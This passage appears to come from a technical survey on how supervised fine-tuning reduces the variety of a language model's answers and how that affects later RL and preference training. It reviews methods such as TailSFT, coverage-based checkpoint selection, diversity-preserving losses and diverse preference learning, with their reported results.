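Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% of the drop in diversity remained after they excluded wrong answers. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, 83% remained. So the loss of useful answers can be much smaller than the drop in overall diversity suggests.

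### How long to train

The number of passes over the demonstrations is easy to change. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on the same 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 passes. Scores on problems like those in the training data levelled off at about eight passes, while scores on less familiar problems peaked at two to four. RL added less to models that had been fine-tuned for too many passes.

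An SFT model's own score is a poor guide to how well it will perform after RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), the model with the best score after SFT was typically not the best after RL, and SFT scores explained only 43% of the variation in final results. Malladi and colleagues report that, in the same study, loss on held-out examples and pass@K for large K were better predictors.

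Too little SFT is also harmful. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that, for the same amount of computation, one pass over a larger dataset usually gave worse results than a few passes over a smaller one, both before and after RL. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trained models to detect security flaws in code, DPO scored 34.9% higher in relative terms when it started from a checkpoint with five passes of SFT rather than one. These results favour a few passes over either one or dozens.

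InstructGPT's 16 passes are well above that range. The reward-model scores and human ratings used to choose that number don't show whether a model trained for fewer passes would have been a better starting point for RLHF.

### Skipping what the model has already learned

Malladi and colleagues designed TailSFT to keep useful responses within reach of later RL. It changes ordinary SFT as follows:

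1. Before training, compute the starting model's loss on each demonstration, averaged over its tokens.
2. During training, compute the current loss on each demonstration in a batch and subtract its starting loss.
3. Drop the demonstrations whose loss has fallen the most, and update the model on the others with the usual SFT loss.

If a batch contains eight demonstrations and the method drops a quarter of them, it trains on the remaining six. In some runs, the share dropped rises gradually from zero to one half, so the model trains on almost all the demonstrations at first.

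An example shows why it helps to compare each loss with its starting value. Suppose a model writes nonsense half the time, story toasts 30% of the time, joke toasts 15% and toasts in verse 5%. The target drops the nonsense and keeps the rest in the same proportions, which gives 60% stories, 30% jokes and 10% verse. Suppose five demonstrations happen to contain four stories, one joke and no verse. SFT that fits them exactly produces 80% stories, 20% jokes and no verse.

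Now suppose training stops on each demonstrated kind of response once its probability is 1.5 times its starting value, and otherwise changes the model as little as possible. Stories then reach 45% and jokes 22.5%. Verse and nonsense share the rest in their original proportions, at about 3% and 29.5%. RL can still sample verse, but the model also still produces a lot of nonsense, which is why this kind of training can lower first-try accuracy.

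Malladi and colleagues prove that, with the best stopping factor, this rule covers the target at least as well as both standard SFT and any rule that stops at one fixed probability for all responses. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the best stopping factor can be 1, which means no training at all. In the toast example, the untrained model already gives every good toast half its target probability, so its coverage profile is perfect for any N above 2.

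TailSFT and two simpler filtering methods all beat standard SFT on pass@8 in the graph task, but TailSFT did slightly worse than the other two. Each graph had eight valid paths, and the starting model had learned to choose among them at random, so its losses gave no useful information about which examples had more room to improve.

### Results on Olmo 3

The main experiments fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on one mathematics dataset or one of three code datasets, then tested it on several benchmarks, for 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than standard SFT in 15 of them, while the changes in pass@1 were mixed. The largest gain was on CruxEval-O, which tests whether a model can predict a program's output. Models trained on the BigCode dataset had a pass@16 of 24.2% with standard SFT and 41.0% with TailSFT. The largest gain in mathematics was on AIME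 problems, from 15.2% with standard SFT to 18.3% with TailSFT, though the base model had scored 20.9% before SFT.

TailSFT didn't help in the other three combinations. Its pass@16 was 0.2 points lower on the mathematics benchmark OMEGA-500. After training on the OpenCodeInstruct dataset, it was 2.7 points lower on HumanEval+ and 1.1 points lower on LiveCodeBench, two coding benchmarks.

The researchers then trained pairs of checkpoints with the same RL procedure. It used automatic checks, with no reward model and no KL penalty. The table gives pass@1 after RL:

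| SFT dataset and test | Standard SFT | TailSFT | Same learning rate in SFT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH-500 problems | 57.7% | 60.3% | Yes |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME | 14.4% | 15.6% | Yes |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 74.7% | 76.3% | Yes |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 70.5% | 73.2% | No |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 69.6% | 73.5% | No |

TailSFT won every comparison, but the two methods did not always use the same learning rate (last column). For BigCode and Magicoder, standard SFT used 0.00003 and TailSFT used 0.00002, so each update moved the TailSFT model less. The study's largest gains, 16.8 points in pass@16 and 3.9 points after RL, both come from these unequal comparisons.

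Malladi and colleagues also report results at equal learning rates for BigCode on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. These are from before RL, and the filtered runs gradually raised the dropped share to one half:

| Learning rate | Standard SFT, pass@1 | Standard SFT, pass@16 | Filtered, pass@1 | Filtered, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 47.5% | 79.5% | 45.6% | 79.7% |
| 0.00002 | 52.6% | 76.7% | 51.7% | 78.7% |
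| 0.00003 | 53.0% | 74.7% | 50.7% | 75.9% |

At the same learning rate, filtering raised pass@16 by at most two points. Cutting the learning rate of standard SFT from 0.00003 to 0.00001 raised pass@16 by almost five points but lowered pass@1 by more than five. Filtering at the middle rate gave nearly the same pass@16 as standard SFT at the lowest rate, with pass@1 about four points higher, so filtering seems to offer a better trade-off.

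The gains after RL with equal learning rates were 1.2 to 2.6 points. Each figure averages three sets of samples from a trained model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Coverage within a single RL batch can't fully explain these gains. After SFT on OpenCodeInstruct, the TailSFT model was no better than the standard one at solving MBPP+ problems within four tries, the number of responses RL sampled per prompt. It was still 1.6 points ahead after RL. RL made ten passes over its prompts, so it had about 40 tries at each, and the TailSFT model may have benefited from its advantage at larger numbers of tries.

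### Predicting when filtering will help

Malladi and colleagues offer a diagnostic, the coverage ratio, that needs only the base model and one standard SFT run. They take problems on which the base model's pass@16 is between 5% and 95%, and estimate pass@16 for each problem before and after SFT as 1 − (1 − p)^16, where p is pass@1. The coverage ratio is the sum of the decreases in pass@16 divided by the sum of the increases.

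Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and standard SFT changes this to 2% on one and 50% on the other. Average accuracy rises from 10% to 26%. But estimated pass@16 falls by 54 points on the first problem and rises by 19 on the second, so the coverage ratio is 2.9. A ratio above 1 means SFT lost more coverage than it gained on these problems.

The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 combinations. TailSFT improved coverage on these problems in 10 of those 11 and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also helped in several combinations with a lower ratio, so a low ratio doesn't rule out a benefit. The researchers evaluated the diagnostic on the same 18 results that prompted it, including those with unequal learning rates, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

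### Choosing a checkpoint by coverage

A team can also keep ordinary SFT and choose more carefully among the checkpoints it saves. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament. For a candidate π and a rival π′, it computes the share of n held-out demonstrations to which the rival gives at least N times the candidate's probability:

(1/n) · (number of demonstrations with π′(y|x)/π(y|x) ≥ N)

A candidate's score is its highest share against any rival, and the candidate with the lowest score wins.

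Of the two earlier toast models, A almost never writes the 1% of toasts that open with a story, and B gives every demonstrated toast 60% of its proper probability. At N = 100, A scores 1% because B is far more likely to give the story toasts. B scores zero because A is never more than about 1.7 times as likely as B to give any demonstrated toast. The tournament therefore picks B, while validation loss would pick A.

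The method is less reliable for small N. Even if one candidate is a perfect model, another can assign N times as much probability to up to 1/N of the demonstrations by concentrating its probability there. Chen and colleagues give a more complicated version that corrects for this by sampling from the candidates. In their graph task, the tournament chose checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

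The tournament needs no answer key, so a team could use it for wedding toasts as well as maths. It can't detect a kind of response that is missing from the demonstrations, or one that all the candidates cover equally badly.

### Changing the loss

Other methods, such as the 2024 loss GEM, change how strongly SFT pushes on each token. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that training with GEM is equivalent to sharpening the model's probabilities before computing the usual loss. Suppose a model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 80% and one alternative 20%. At a sharpening temperature of 0.5, the loss treats these as 94% and 6%. The push towards the demonstrated token is proportional to the gap between its probability and 100%, which shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6, so the alternative keeps more of its probability.

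Focal loss instead multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's current probability. With γ = 2, a token with a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.01, so training focuses more on rare patterns. Klypa and Cherednichenko combine the two ideas in a loss called TOFU. On the short writing prompts, TOFU reduced the overlap between Mistral 12B's answers from 44.5 with standard SFT to 21.2, compared with 27.7 for GEM and 29.3 for focal loss. TOFU also lowered the quality score from 4.2 to 4.0.

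In mathematics, the loss of accuracy could be much larger. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B on GSM8K, TOFU raised the share of problems solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0% but lowered average accuracy per attempt from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko didn't test whether RL could turn the extra coverage into better final accuracy.

Several other projects did run RL after SFT, on math problems with automatic checks. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages diversity only at tokens where the model has several plausible choices. This raised average scores after RL by 2.1 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits overconfident updates with a clipping rule similar to PPO's. Its models improved slowly at first during RL but eventually overtook those from standard SFT.

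*PriFT* (2026) uses the pretrained model's probabilities to guide SFT. Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way reached an average accuracy of 47.7% after RL, five points above the best alternative. DFT, an earlier method that reweights tokens as training proceeds, produced a better SFT model than standard training, but that model gained less from RL.

A new loss may be unnecessary if the data are good enough. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary SFT generalises well when the prompts are varied and the demonstrations include step-by-step reasoning. But good generalisation doesn't guarantee coverage, since a model can solve new problems reliably and still approach them all in the same way.

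### Does a more varied start help with preferences?

The most direct test comes from robotics. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a simulated robot arm's policy to carry a bowl to a stove. Each version learned from 100 artificial demonstrations with an average carrying height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. The researchers then used preferences to push both policies towards carrying the bowl higher.

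In each round, the robot made 40 attempts, and a program selected the highest 40% of the successful ones. The policy learned to imitate both the selected attempts and all successful attempts so far, and the method then exaggerated the difference between the two. In the idealised version, if p⁺ is the distribution of selected attempts and p the distribution of all of them, the next policy is proportional to

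p · (p⁺/p)^w

These experiments use w = 5, so a movement twice as common among the selected attempts becomes 32 times as likely before rescaling.

Both policies went well beyond their demonstrations, but starting from the more varied set helped one go further and fail less often. It reached about 24 cm while succeeding at the task more than 85% of the time. The other reached about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%.

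Applying this result to RLHF requires some caution. The program ranked attempts by measured height, so its rankings had none of the noise or bias of human judgements. The demonstrations also varied in the same quality that the preferences rewarded. An SFT dataset with many styles of joke might not help a model learn to tell better stories.

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how the SFT learning rate affects later DPO. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a standard set of conversations, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback's AI-labelled comparisons. Lowering the SFT learning rate improved results after DPO, in one case raising the win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%. They argue that the SFT loss has no effective KL penalty, so smaller updates help keep the model close to the pretrained one. Their results fit the coverage gains from lower learning rates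 in the TailSFT experiments, but they measured win rates, not the variety of the models' responses.

A modest increase in variety could noticeably change what labellers see. If an SFT method made story toasts three times as common, labellers would see about nine times as many pairs in which both toasts tell a story, though they would probably also have to reject more bad toasts.

Preference training can then remove much of the variety that SFT preserved. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two answers that the reference gives equally often, where 80% of people prefer one and 20% the other. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Even if labellers saw both kinds of answer in the first round, those in the next round would see almost only the popular one.

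Slocum and colleagues address this by splitting the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights:

E[r(x,y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its answers are more varied. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the policy gives answers that are unlikely under the reference. Setting α = β gives the usual KL penalty, while α = 1 would preserve the 80/20 split in the example. When Mistral 7B Instruct was trained on Anthropic's early human comparisons, a DPO version of this objective increased the variety of answers with less loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature after ordinary DPO.
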